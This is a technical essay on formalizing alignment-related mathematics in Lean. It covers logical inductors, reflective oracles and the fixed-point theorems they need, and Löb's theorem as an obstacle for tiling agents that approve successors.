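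*Complexitylib*, a separate Lean library for complexity theory, fills much of this gap. It proves that its class P, the problems that Turing machines can decide in polynomial time, matches CSLib's version. It also contains a universal machine that can simulate any other with polynomial overhead, which would help with running a list of programs under time limits. The library also includes Cobham's theorem, which shows that the polynomial-time functions are exactly those built from simple starting functions using a few operations. A formalizer could show that a trader is efficient by building its strategies with these operations, without designing a Turing machine.

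The existence proof does not use the traders' polynomial time limit, only the fact that the traders can be listed. The limit matters in proofs about how logical inductors behave, which have to show that a particular profitable trader is efficient. Even there, a project could first prove its theorems for any class of traders closed under a short list of operations, and check later that the polynomial-time traders form such a class. This would suit the theory, since Garrabrant and colleagues say their method would also work with linear-time traders, although the resulting market would have fewer of the properties they prove. To connect the theory to a complexity library, the formalizer would have to make a trader's time limit polynomial in n itself, not in the number of digits of n.

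### Four layers of work

*Logical Induction* is too long to formalize as a single target, but it divides into layers. The first is an existence theorem that does not involve computability. For any countable class of traders and any deductive process, there is a sequence of real-valued price lists that no trader in the class exploits. This covers polynomial-time traders, because each has a program and there are only countably many programs.

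The theorem is not trivial, even though it allows uncomputable prices. For example, pricing each sentence at 1 if it is true in one fixed model of the axioms and at 0 otherwise would fail. Some sentence that the axioms do not settle would have price 0, so a trader could take a free share of it every day and never lose anything. The trader's net worth would grow without limit in worlds where the sentence is true, and some of those worlds stay plausible forever.

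The second layer is the algorithm. Lean can run many functions directly, but running a function doesn't prove that some Turing machine computes it. *Complexitylib* makes a similar distinction and bases its computability claims on how its machines behave. To prove the paper's theorem in this sense, a formalizer has to encode price lists, strategies and finite parts of worlds as data, and show that all three subroutines are computable. This requires little new mathematics but a lot of detailed work, much of which AI tools could probably do.

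The third layer covers convergence, coherence and calibration. These theorems hold for every logical inductor, so their proofs use the criterion, not the construction. One person could work on them while another works on existence, as long as both use the same definitions. Until the existence theorem is finished, though, there would be no Lean proof that these theorems apply to anything.

The convergence theorem states that the price of each sentence converges to a limit. Otherwise, for some sentence φ, there would be a p and an ε > 0 such that the price of φ fell below p − ε and rose above p + ε infinitely often. A trader could buy low, sell high and earn at least 2ε per share each time. This sketch needs two changes to become a proof. Buying at a sharp threshold is discontinuous, so the trader has to increase its purchases gradually as the price falls. It also has to limit its holdings.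 A trader that bought 10 shares in one dip, then 100 and then 1,000 would profit from every completed round, but its possible losses in the middle of a round would be unbounded.

The paper's trader always holds between zero and one share. Its cash is then at least −p plus ε/2 times the number of shares it has ever bought or sold, and that number grows without limit. The written strategy gets longer each day because it refers to all previous trades, so the formalizer must prove that its length grows only polynomially.

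Coherence is somewhat easier. If the axioms prove φ but its price settles below 1 − ε, a trader that buys one share a day eventually gains at least ε every day. Similar traders show that refutable sentences have a limiting price of 0, and that when two sentences are mutually exclusive, the limiting price of their disjunction is the sum of their limiting prices. A 1964 theorem of Haim Gaifman, which a Lean version would also need, then implies that the limiting prices define a probability measure on the worlds consistent with the axioms.

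Calibration requires more mathematical machinery. Ideally, about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents would turn out to be true. The paper proves a weaker result for suitable sequences of sentences that the axioms prove or disprove: the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, but it may not stay close to zero.

The fourth layer concerns what a logical inductor learns about its own prices. One theorem covers sentences that each state that a particular price on day n lies between two given bounds. The market learns to price these sentences near $1 when they are true by a clear margin and near $0 when they are false by a clear margin. Another theorem covers a sequence of sentences, each true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Their prices converge to 80 cents and stay so close to it that no efficient trader can profit by guessing whether each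 price will be above or below it.

These theorems need a formula of arithmetic that describes the market's computation, and the self-referential ones also need a way to write sentences that mention their own prices. FormalizedFormalLogic, the project behind *Foundation*, has mechanized both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, so much of the coded arithmetic should already exist. The remaining work would be to connect it to a Lean definition of the market and to define the market's expected values for uncertain quantities.

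The table gives rough estimates of the effort needed to formalize each part, with the existence theorem counted as 1 and a general proof of Brouwer's theorem left out.

| Part | Main work | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Existence for a countable class of traders | Definitions, market maker, budgeter, weighted sum of traders | 1 |
| Computable algorithm | Encoding the data, rational search, programs with time limits | 2–3 |
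| Convergence and coherence | Two families of traders, proof that they are efficient, Gaifman's theorem | 1–2 |
| Calibration and statistical patterns | General results about weighted combinations of sentences | 3–4 |
| Expectations and self-trust | Describing the market in arithmetic, self-referential sentences | 4–6 |

These figures are guesses based on the length of the proofs and the missing prerequisites. The construction takes about eight pages of the paper. The appendix proofs of convergence, coherence and the statistical properties take about 25, and those on expectations, introspection and self-trust about 11. The self-trust results have the highest estimate despite their shorter proofs because they use most of the earlier machinery and formalizing them requires connecting two separately built libraries.

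The first layer probably offers the most reusable mathematics for the effort it takes. Its method of pooling traders resembles standard ways of combining forecasts from many experts, so a general version could interest people who work on prediction and machine learning. The arithmetic description of the market would have far fewer uses outside this theory.

### Open problems that use logical inductors

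Logical induction bears most directly on whether an agent can trust its own future reasoning. By Löb's theorem, an agent that relies only on proofs cannot trust its own proofs in general. "Logical Induction" proves a self-trust theorem that gives a probabilistic alternative. Roughly, a logical inductor assigns φ a probability of at least 95%, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above 95%.

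The exact statement replaces "more than 95%" with a gradual threshold, because a sharp one fails for some sentences. Suppose φ states that its own price on a particular later day will be below 50 cents. If the price that day is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the market should not trust that price. The theorem allows for this exception but still guarantees trust in ordinary cases.

For any computable function f, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic also learns to expect that no contradiction has a proof from its axioms of length f(n) or less. It can learn the same about consistent stronger theories. But its price for the sentence that Peano arithmetic is consistent never approaches $1, since the axioms leave that sentence undecided. All these results concern a market's confidence in its own later prices or in a fixed theory. Confidence in a successor that uses a different algorithm would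 require a new theorem.

To choose well, an agent needs sensible estimates of what would happen if it took each available action, but logical induction does not yet guarantee them. A deterministic agent that compares three actions will take only one, so the statement that it takes either of the others is provably false. A logical inductor has prices for such statements before anyone refutes them. These prices may be reasonable, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not prove that they are and list the question as open. They also left open how a logical inductor could concentrate its computing time on the sentences that matter for a decision. Neither question is stated precisely enough to formalize, so for now one could formalize only the definitions of markets and prices in Lean.

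In September 2026, Levine proposed a more specific use for logical inductors. A program that reads an opponent's source code may have to act before it can prove what the opponent will do. If φ states that the opponent cooperates, the program can act on the price a logical inductor assigns to φ, treating it as a degree of confidence. This would extend the work on program cooperation, where a program either finds a proof in time or does not. However, logical induction's guarantees apply to long sequences of sentences and provide little assurance about a single encounter with one opponent. Levine ends the discussion of cooperation with an open problem about the length of proofs in a bounded version of Löb's theorem, and people can work on that problem without logical inductors.

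### Guarantees at finite times

The most common complaint about logical induction is that its guarantees are asymptotic. *Logical Induction* proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore give nonsensical prices for its first trillion days.

A better algorithm cannot remove this problem entirely. Suppose we could compute, for every sentence φ and every ε > 0, a deadline after which the price of φ must stay above 1 − ε if φ is provable. We could then decide whether φ is provable by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and one for an ε and a day after its deadline when the price is at or below 1 − ε. If φ has no proof, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds for some ε. Exactly one search would always finish. But no algorithm can decide provability in a theory that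 can describe computations, so no logical inductor has computable deadlines for all φ and ε.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, but they prove that logical inductors can learn a pattern long before the proofs are found. If a program can efficiently write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long its proof is. This is an advantage over waiting for proofs, but the result doesn't tell us how large n must be before the price gets close to $1. They also suggest that simplified versions with a limited set of fast traders might work in practice, just as practical methods for combining forecasts work even though the theoretical ideal is uncomputable. They leave that experiment to others.

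The construction gives some finite guarantees that the criterion leaves out. The firm gains less than $1, and all the other copies together cost it at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For example, one trader profits when the prices of φ and not-φ don't add up to $1. It never loses money, so a budget of $1 is enough. It earns more than a cent on every day when the sum is off by more than 10 cents, so its maximum profit limits the number of such days. If it is number 100 on the list, the limit is about 10³³ days after it joins, which is too high to be useful in practice.

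A short list of traders gives a much better bound. Suppose the firm adds up the trades of ten traders from the first day, each with a budget of $1. The firm still gains less than $1 and the other nine traders can lose at most $9, so no trader can gain more than $10. The prices of φ and not-φ can then be off by more than 10 cents on fewer than 1,000 days. This bound doesn't limit when those days occur, so it is compatible with the result about deadlines.

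A Lean project could prove a profit limit of this kind as part of the first layer, with the weights and budgets as parameters. This should add little work, because the existence theorem already uses the same inequalities. People who want to test small versions of the algorithm would also have a theorem that applies to those versions.

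## Reflective oracles and the fixed-point theorems they need

The market maker in logical induction finds its prices with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Reflective oracles need a similar theorem, for a different reason. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins otherwise. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If each could predict the other, the first would copy the second's choice and the second would avoid the first's, so no pair of choices is consistent. If each tries to predict by running the other's code, neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids both problems by giving programs access to an oracle that answers some questions at random.

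### What the oracle must answer

The machines in this theory are Turing machines with two extra instructions. One flips a coin with any rational probability of heads, and the other puts a question to the oracle. A question consists of a machine M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and it asks roughly whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may call the same oracle. Let P₁ and P₀ be the probabilities that M outputs 1 and 0 when it runs with the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every question:

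- If P₁ > p, it answers yes with certainty.
- If P₀ > 1 − p, it answers no with certainty.

The two conditions can't both apply, because P₁ + P₀ is at most 1. If neither applies, the oracle may answer yes with any probability. Separate calls are independent, so a list of yes-probabilities, one for each question, describes an oracle completely.

Let L be a machine that asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than p = 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes with certainty and q would be 1, a contradiction. If q were above 1/2, L would output 1 less than half the time, so q would have to be 0, which is also a contradiction. At q = 1/2, L outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle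 can answer by flipping a fair coin. If p were 0.7 instead, the same reasoning would give q = 0.3.

If a machine queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and outputs the answer, q can be 0, 1/2 or 1, so there are many reflective oracles. A machine that runs forever has P₁ = P₀ = 0, and any answer about it is acceptable, so the oracle doesn't have to solve the halting problem.

Even so, no ordinary program can serve as the oracle. If one could, a machine D could calculate, to within 1/4, the probability that the program answers yes to the question about D with p = 1/2. Suppose D outputs 0 if its estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. If D outputs 1, the program must answer yes with certainty, so D's estimate is at least 3/4 and D outputs 0. If D outputs 0, the program must answer no with certainty, so the estimate is at most 1/4 and D outputs 1. Both cases are contradictions, so a proof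 that reflective oracles exist cannot work by giving an algorithm that answers the questions.

### The original existence proof

Fallenstein and colleagues represent a candidate oracle by an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. For each question (M, p), the list contains the probability q(M, p) that the oracle answers yes. For each machine M, it also contains a number v(M), which stands for the probability that M outputs 1. They count the contents of a machine's tapes as part of the machine, so running a machine for one step gives another machine with its own entries in the list.

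The proof specifies which lists may follow a given list. The new q(M, p) is 1 if the old v(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The new v(M) depends only on M's first step.

| First step of M | New v(M) |
|---|---|
| Halt with output 1 | 1 |
| Halt with output 0 | 0 |
| Halt with any other output | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| Compute, and continue as N | v(N) |
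| Flip a coin, and continue as N with probability r, otherwise as N′ | r·v(N) + (1 − r)·v(N′) |
| Ask a question with yes-probability q, and continue as N on yes, as N′ on no | q·v(N) + (1 − q)·v(N′) |

Suppose some list may follow itself. Induction on T shows that v(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. As T grows, this gives P₁ ≤ v(M) ≤ 1 − P₀. If P₁ > p, then v(M) > p and the oracle answers yes. If P₀ > 1 − p, then v(M) < p and it answers no. The list therefore describes a reflective oracle.

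Kakutani's theorem gives conditions under which such points exist in finite-dimensional spaces. Let K be a nonempty compact convex set, and let F assign to each point x of K a nonempty convex subset F(x) of K. Suppose F has a closed graph, which means that if xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y and each yₙ is in F(xₙ), then y is in F(x). Then some x in K is in F(x).

The lists above are infinitely long, so Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1952 extension of the theorem to infinite dimensions. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) proves a similar extension to find Nash equilibria in games with continuous payoffs. The version in Delatte's lecture notes, *Lecture 1. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Ky Fan fixed point theorem* (2022), covers every locally convex Hausdorff space, which is far more general than a countable list of numbers requires.

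### A cheaper proof

A formalizer can avoid the infinite-dimensional theorem by solving for finitely many questions at a time and combining the solutions by compactness. This works only if the two conditions on the oracle still hold in the limit, which isn't obvious because output probabilities can jump. Consider a machine that repeats a question until the answer is yes and then outputs 1. It outputs 1 with probability 1 if the yes-probability is positive, however small, but runs forever if the yes-probability is 0. So as the yes-probability tends to 0, P₁ stays at 1 and then drops to 0 at the limit.

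P₁ is lower semicontinuous, which means it can drop in the limit but never jump up. Within T steps, M's coin flips and the answers to its questions can turn out in at most 2ᵀ ways, so the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps is a polynomial in finitely many yes-probabilities. These polynomials never decrease as T grows, and P₁ is their limit. If P₁ exceeds p for some oracle, then one of the polynomials also exceeds p there. That polynomial still exceeds p for every oracle close enough to the first, so P₁ does too.

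The oracles with P₁ ≤ p therefore form a closed set. The first condition on the oracle is that either P₁ ≤ p or the yes-probability is 1. Both alternatives define closed sets, so their union is closed. The same argument with P₀ shows that the second condition also defines a closed set.

Pick any n questions, and let the oracle answer no to all the others. Each point of the n-dimensional cube [0,1]ⁿ gives the probabilities of answering yes to the chosen questions. Let F map each point to the set of points whose coordinates are 1 where the oracle should answer yes, 0 where it should answer no, and anything in [0,1] elsewhere. These sets are convex, and F has a closed graph by lower semicontinuity, so by Kakutani's theorem some oracle meets the conditions for all n questions. The space of all oracles is a product of intervals, so it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. In a compact space, a family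 of closed sets has a common point whenever every finite subfamily does, so some oracle meets the conditions for every question. Mathlib already contains both facts about compactness.

A further change makes Brouwer's theorem, which concerns ordinary continuous functions, sufficient. The change is to adjust the yes-probabilities gradually, as the market maker does with prices. Let the new q(M, p) be

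max(0, min(1, q(M, p) + v(M) − p)).

This leaves q(M, p) unchanged only if v(M) = p, or v(M) > p and q(M, p) = 1, or v(M) < p and q(M, p) = 0. Its fixed points therefore obey the same rule as before. If we also set v(M) to 0 for machines that halt with an output other than 0 or 1, every list has exactly one successor. Each new number depends continuously on at most three old ones, so the whole map is continuous. The existence of a reflective oracle then follows from a general fact that doesn't mention machines:

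```lean
theorem cube_fixed_point {ι : Type*}
    (f : (ι → unitInterval) → (ι → unitInterval))
    (hf : Continuous f) : ∃ x, f x = x := by
  sorry
```

Here `ι` is any set of coordinates, finite or infinite, and `unitInterval` is Mathlib's name for the interval [0, 1]. The proof starts by choosing finitely many coordinates and setting the others to 0. Brouwer's theorem then gives a point whose chosen coordinates f leaves unchanged. For each coordinate, the points where f leaves that coordinate unchanged form a closed set, so compactness gives a point where f leaves every coordinate unchanged.

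With Brouwer's theorem available, this part should be short, and the main work specific to oracles is the induction on T. A project can start without Turing machines, because the proof uses only a set of states and a rule that assigns each state one of the six kinds of first step in the table. The project would need Turing machines for theorems about agents that contain each other's source code. Mathlib has Kleene's second recursion theorem, which allows such self-reference for ordinary programs, but the project would have to extend it to machines with coins and an oracle. Proving existence alone would probably take less work than the first layer of logical induction, since it needs no traders or budgets.

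### Which fixed-point theorems Lean has

Mathlib has long contained Banach's contraction principle, which applies to functions that bring all points closer together. It does not apply here because such functions have exactly one fixed point, and there are many reflective oracles.

In September 2025, Lyu announced a Lean 4 proof of Brouwer's theorem in *Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem*, based on a combinatorial theorem of Herbert Scarf. Given a continuous function from a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) to itself, the proof places ever finer grids on the simplex and uses Scarf's theorem to find groups of grid points that shrink toward a limit. At the limit, the function can change the coordinates in only one direction, but they must still add up to 1, so it cannot change them at all and the limit is a fixed point.

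*Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, extends this approach to products of simplices and uses the result to prove that finite games have Nash equilibria. A cube is a product of line segments, which are one-dimensional simplices, so the theorem for products covers the case that reflective oracles need.

AI systems have since proved most of the related theorems as well. Lean's developers maintain a public set of hard formalization problems, and by June 1, 2026, Lean's leaderboard listed ByteDance's Seed Prover as having solved four of them, the Brouwer, Kakutani, Schauder and Nash theorems. According to Lean's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* page, four different AI systems solved that problem within a week. Axiom Prover solved the same four theorems between late August and mid-October, according to Lean's later leaderboard. The Kakutani theorem is therefore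 no longer an open formalization problem.

| Theorem | Where it gives a fixed point | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | Continuous functions in finite dimensions | Lyu's, and several by AI |
| Kakutani | Set-valued maps in finite dimensions | Several by AI |
| Schauder | Continuous functions on compact convex sets in Banach spaces | Several by AI |
| Fan and Glicksberg | Set-valued maps in locally convex spaces | None apparently public |

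A solved benchmark problem doesn't necessarily provide a reusable library theorem. According to Lean's description of the benchmark, a solution only has to be correct and pass the comparator tests, and readable or reusable code is not a goal. In mid-2026, the Schauder page listed part of Sperner's lemma, the usual combinatorial route to Brouwer's theorem, as already in Mathlib, but the theorem itself was still under review in pull request #36770. Anyone starting a project should first check whether that request has been merged.

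In the meantime, a proof of Brouwer's theorem can be imported from Lean Pool, an archive of 406 finished Lean projects outside Mathlib. Its maintainers keep them all working with the latest version. A team on the leaderboard imported the proof, along with other projects from the archive, while formalizing a theorem of John Pardon's about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Mathlib still lacked Brouwer's theorem at the time.

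An earlier Lean proof of Brouwer's theorem did not get such maintenance. Brendan Seamas Murphy wrote it in Lean 3 using homology, a way of distinguishing shapes by algebra, and it was already out of date with Mathlib when Murphy finished it. In the chat thread started by metakuntyyy (2024), *Brouwer's theorem*, a user who wanted the theorem for game theory could not get the proof to compile. Mathlib's treatment of homology had changed so much that experienced contributors recommended rewriting the proof, using the old code as a detailed plan.

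Other proof assistants have had Brouwer's theorem for much longer than Lean. Lean's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* page lists versions in Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (under its former name, Coq). Isabelle's *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* is Robert Himmelmann's translation of John Harrison's HOL Light proof, which uses an argument of Kuhn's instead of Sperner's lemma. The earlier versions help only with the fixed-point step, which a reflective-oracle project in Lean can now import too, so they're hardly a reason to use a different proof assistant.

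Formalizing Fan's theorem in full might not take much work. *A short proof of Fan's fixed point theorem* (Terkelsen, 1974) derives it in two pages from Brouwer's theorem and a partition of unity, a standard way of blending local choices into one continuous function. But reflective oracles don't need the extra generality, so a project would have to want the full theorem for other mathematics.

### Uses outside alignment

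Fixed-point theorems have an unusually large audience for a prerequisite of an alignment theory. Game theorists use them to prove that equilibria exist.

Schauder's theorem has a different audience, people who work on differential equations. Suppose we want a function u that starts at u₀ and satisfies u′(t) = g(u(t)) for a continuous g. Integrating both sides turns this into

u(t) = u₀ + ∫₀ᵗ g(u(s)) ds,

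so a solution is a fixed point of the map that sends u to the right-hand side. On a short enough time interval, this map sends a suitable compact convex set of functions into itself, and Schauder's theorem gives a solution. Lean's Schauder page mentions active demand for this theorem and its relatives from people formalizing partial differential equations.

Demand is high enough that someone else may well add a reusable Brouwer theorem to Mathlib. An alignment team would do better to help review the existing proofs than to write another.

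### Agents that predict one another

Fallenstein and colleagues use reflective oracles to define an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The definition uses a machine E that simulates the world once with each action, obtains utilities u₁ and u₀ between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. E's overall probability of outputting 1 is therefore greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent queries the oracle about E with p = 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The simulated world can contain other agents of the same kind without causing an infinite regress, because each agent makes only one call to the oracle.

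In Matching Pennies, let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads (action 1). The first player's E outputs 1 with probability y, and the second player's with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and y would be 0. If y were below 1/2, the first would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads and y would be 1. Hence y = 1/2, and similar reasoning gives x = 1/2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

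By the general theorem, the agents' choice probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the reflectivity conditions for the agents' questions. The existence of reflective oracles therefore implies Nash's theorem for games with two actions per player and rational payoffs. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle, so the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play when there are several.

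Games can also produce oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues consider n questions about machines that ask only those n questions, and at most B of them in any run. They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give valid yes-probabilities for all n questions. Each question has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 is the yes-probability, and B copies that provide independent samples of it. Each copy plays a version of Matching Pennies against an auxiliary player, which forces the copy to use the same probability as the main player. For the machine L above, n and B are both 1, so three players are enough. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria yields a working oracle for these questions, though no algorithm yields one for all questions at once.

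The agents don't always do well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating then lowers a player's payoff by 1/3 whatever the other does. If action 1 means cooperating, E outputs 1 with probability 1/3, so the oracle must answer no and both agents defect. This happens even if the agents are identical, because each evaluates its actions by their causal effects and treats the other's choice as fixed.

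Reflective oracles have had their greatest influence on the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a class of hypotheses, and the usual guarantee that its predictions become accurate requires that class to contain the truth. If the environment contains another Bayesian agent, the class must include that agent's behavior. But an agent that considers all computable environments is generally not computable itself, so two such agents are outside each other's hypothesis classes. A class of oracle machines can avoid this problem because agents that use the oracle are themselves oracle machines.

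In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used this idea to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the optimal policies of Bayesian agents who reason about the class. They found that these Bayesian agents may still fail to learn to act well, because they may never explore enough. Agents that pick a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs, and act on it for a while, converge to approximate Nash equilibria. They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to its yes-probabilities. The compactness proof above doesn't establish this, so a Lean version would need a separate argument.

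*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work to study agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, so it can cooperate with an identical copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper first assumes a grain of truth and proves that the agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium. It then uses reflective oracles to construct agents for which the assumption holds.

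This division suits formalization because one group could prove the convergence results in Lean with the grain of truth as an explicit hypothesis, while another formalizes the oracles needed to satisfy it. The second job is much smaller, since the existence proof for reflective oracles takes less than two pages, while Meulemans and colleagues need 67 pages of appendix for their proofs. The oracle definition is also more stable. It has hardly changed since 2015, whereas the equilibrium concepts are only a year old and other researchers may still revise them.

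## Tiling agents and the logic of provability

Reflective oracles answer an agent's questions about other agents of its own kind. An agent that relies on proofs has no such oracle, and it runs into difficulty when it considers building another agent like itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 draft. According to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at two workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

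### Approving a successor

The agent has a goal G and a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic. It takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. One available action is to build a successor that has the same goal, theory and rule but thinks faster or observes more. The parent can't predict everything such a successor will do; if it could, it would have little need for one. Its trust in the successor therefore has to rest on the successor's general properties, not on predictions of its actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the 2013 draft's name for this requirement, the Vingean Principle.

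The parent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves φ(b), the sentence "if the successor takes b, then G". The arithmetical sentence □φ(b) formalizes "T proves φ(b)". To approve the successor, the parent has to infer φ(b) from □φ(b) without knowing which b the successor will choose. T must therefore prove □φ(b) → φ(b) for every b.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

The box obeys three rules, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

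- D1: If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof is a finite object whose correctness T can verify. D2 states inside T that proofs of φ → ψ and φ combine into a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 stated inside T.

In this notation, Löb's theorem says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

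| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Choice of ψ |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Step 1 and D1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Step 2 and D2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Step 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □ψ → □φ | Step 4 and D3 |
| 6 | □ψ → φ | Step 5 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 7 | ψ | Step 6 and the choice of ψ |
| 8 | □ψ | Step 7 and D1 |
| 9 | φ | Steps 6 and 8 |

(The bounded version that Duclaux and colleagues use also limits the length of proofs.)

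Suppose T proved □φ(b) → φ(b) for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ(b) for every b, and the successor's rule would permit any action. This is the Löbian obstacle. It does not arise if the successor has only three possible actions and the parent can prove each one harmless, because the parent then does not need to trust T in general.

A designer could add a special rule that lets the agent build any machine that provably acts only on T's proofs. This is safe if everything T proves is true, and it allows faster successors. But the agent's own reasoning about G would not support this exception, and the agent still could not approve a successor with a stronger theory.

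### Three ways around the obstacle

The simplest method gives each successor a weaker theory than its parent. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus, for every formula φ(x), the axiom "for every x, if Tₖ proves φ(x), then φ(x)". An agent that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, and so on down to T₀. An agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor that also uses T₀. All these theories are true of the natural numbers, by induction on k. However, the first agent's theory limits the number of generations. Extending the sequence to infinite ordinals still allows only finitely many generations, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

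A second method uses an infinite descending chain of theories. This is easiest when the goal is that no disaster ever happens and a computation can check each moment for disasters. If the claim that no disaster ever happens is false, Peano arithmetic can refute it by proving that a particular disaster happens, so no consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic proves the claim. The parent then only needs to know that its successor's theory is consistent.

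The obvious chain defines Tₙ as Peano arithmetic plus "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", for every n, but all these theories are inconsistent. Let S be Peano arithmetic plus "some Tₙ is consistent". Within S, take an n for which Tₙ is consistent. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ proves everything S does, and S must be consistent too. S therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It follows that Peano arithmetic proves that no Tₙ is consistent, and this is true because Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

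An escape clause in the axiom added to each Tₙ repairs the chain. The axiom becomes "unless n is the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", where ZFC is the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, each Tₙ proves that n is not such a code, so it still proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

To show that the new chain works, first suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some k beyond n encodes a proof of a contradiction, so the axiom added to Tₖ holds trivially and Tₖ amounts to Peano arithmetic. Working back from k, each theory down to Tₙ adds only a true statement, so Tₙ is consistent. This whole argument can be proved in ZFC. Now suppose that Tₙ is inconsistent. ZFC then proves that Tₙ is inconsistent and, by the argument above, proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can do this only if it is inconsistent. Hence if ZFC is consistent,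 so is every Tₙ.

However, consistency does not support every goal. An agent that aims to finish a task eventually would need its successor's theory to be right about claims that something exists. Suppose each theory included, with the same escape clause, the assumption that everything the next one proves is true. Let P be the statement that every theory in this chain proves "ZFC is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic proved P, each Tₙ would prove that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZFC inconsistent. If Tₙ also assumed ZFC consistent, it would imply that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, and so that ZFC is inconsistent. This contradiction means that Tₙ would prove ZFC inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can formalize this argument, so it proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. Every theory in the chain would therefore prove the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent.

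The third method, parametric polymorphism, uses one theory for all generations. It adds a constant κ to the language of arithmetic, which stands for an unspecified natural number. The theory T_κ has the usual axioms and, for every formula φ(x, κ), the axiom "for every x, if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1)". These axioms are true for every value of κ, by induction. When κ = 0, they are trivially true. If they are true for κ = n, then everything T_κ proves is true for κ = n, which is what the axioms assert for κ = n + 1.

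An agent that uses T_κ acts when it can prove that there will be no disaster in the next κ steps. Its successor acts one step later, on a proof of the same kind. The parent can infer from the existence of that proof that there will be no disaster in the κ − 1 steps after the successor acts. The parent checks the current step directly, so all κ steps are covered and it can approve the successor. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

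The line of agents can continue forever, but no agent in it can prove that κ is above 0, let alone that the goal holds forever. Someone outside the line who accepts that T_κ is true for every κ can conclude that the goal holds forever. The method also needs a goal that divides into time steps.

The arguments about the theories are complete except for the coding of formulas as numbers, but the claims about agents are still sketches. To mechanize those claims, someone must first choose the arithmetical sentence that means "the successor takes b", state what an agent does when it finds no proof, and specify how its actions affect the world. The 2013 draft also extends its agents to uncertain environments, though its abstract calls the probabilistic part very crude.

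### Trust without proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues start from this observation. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. A property tiles if an agent's earlier stages trust its later stages to keep that property. Demski and colleagues also apply this definition of trust to people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and to an AI system deciding whether to leave human choices alone.

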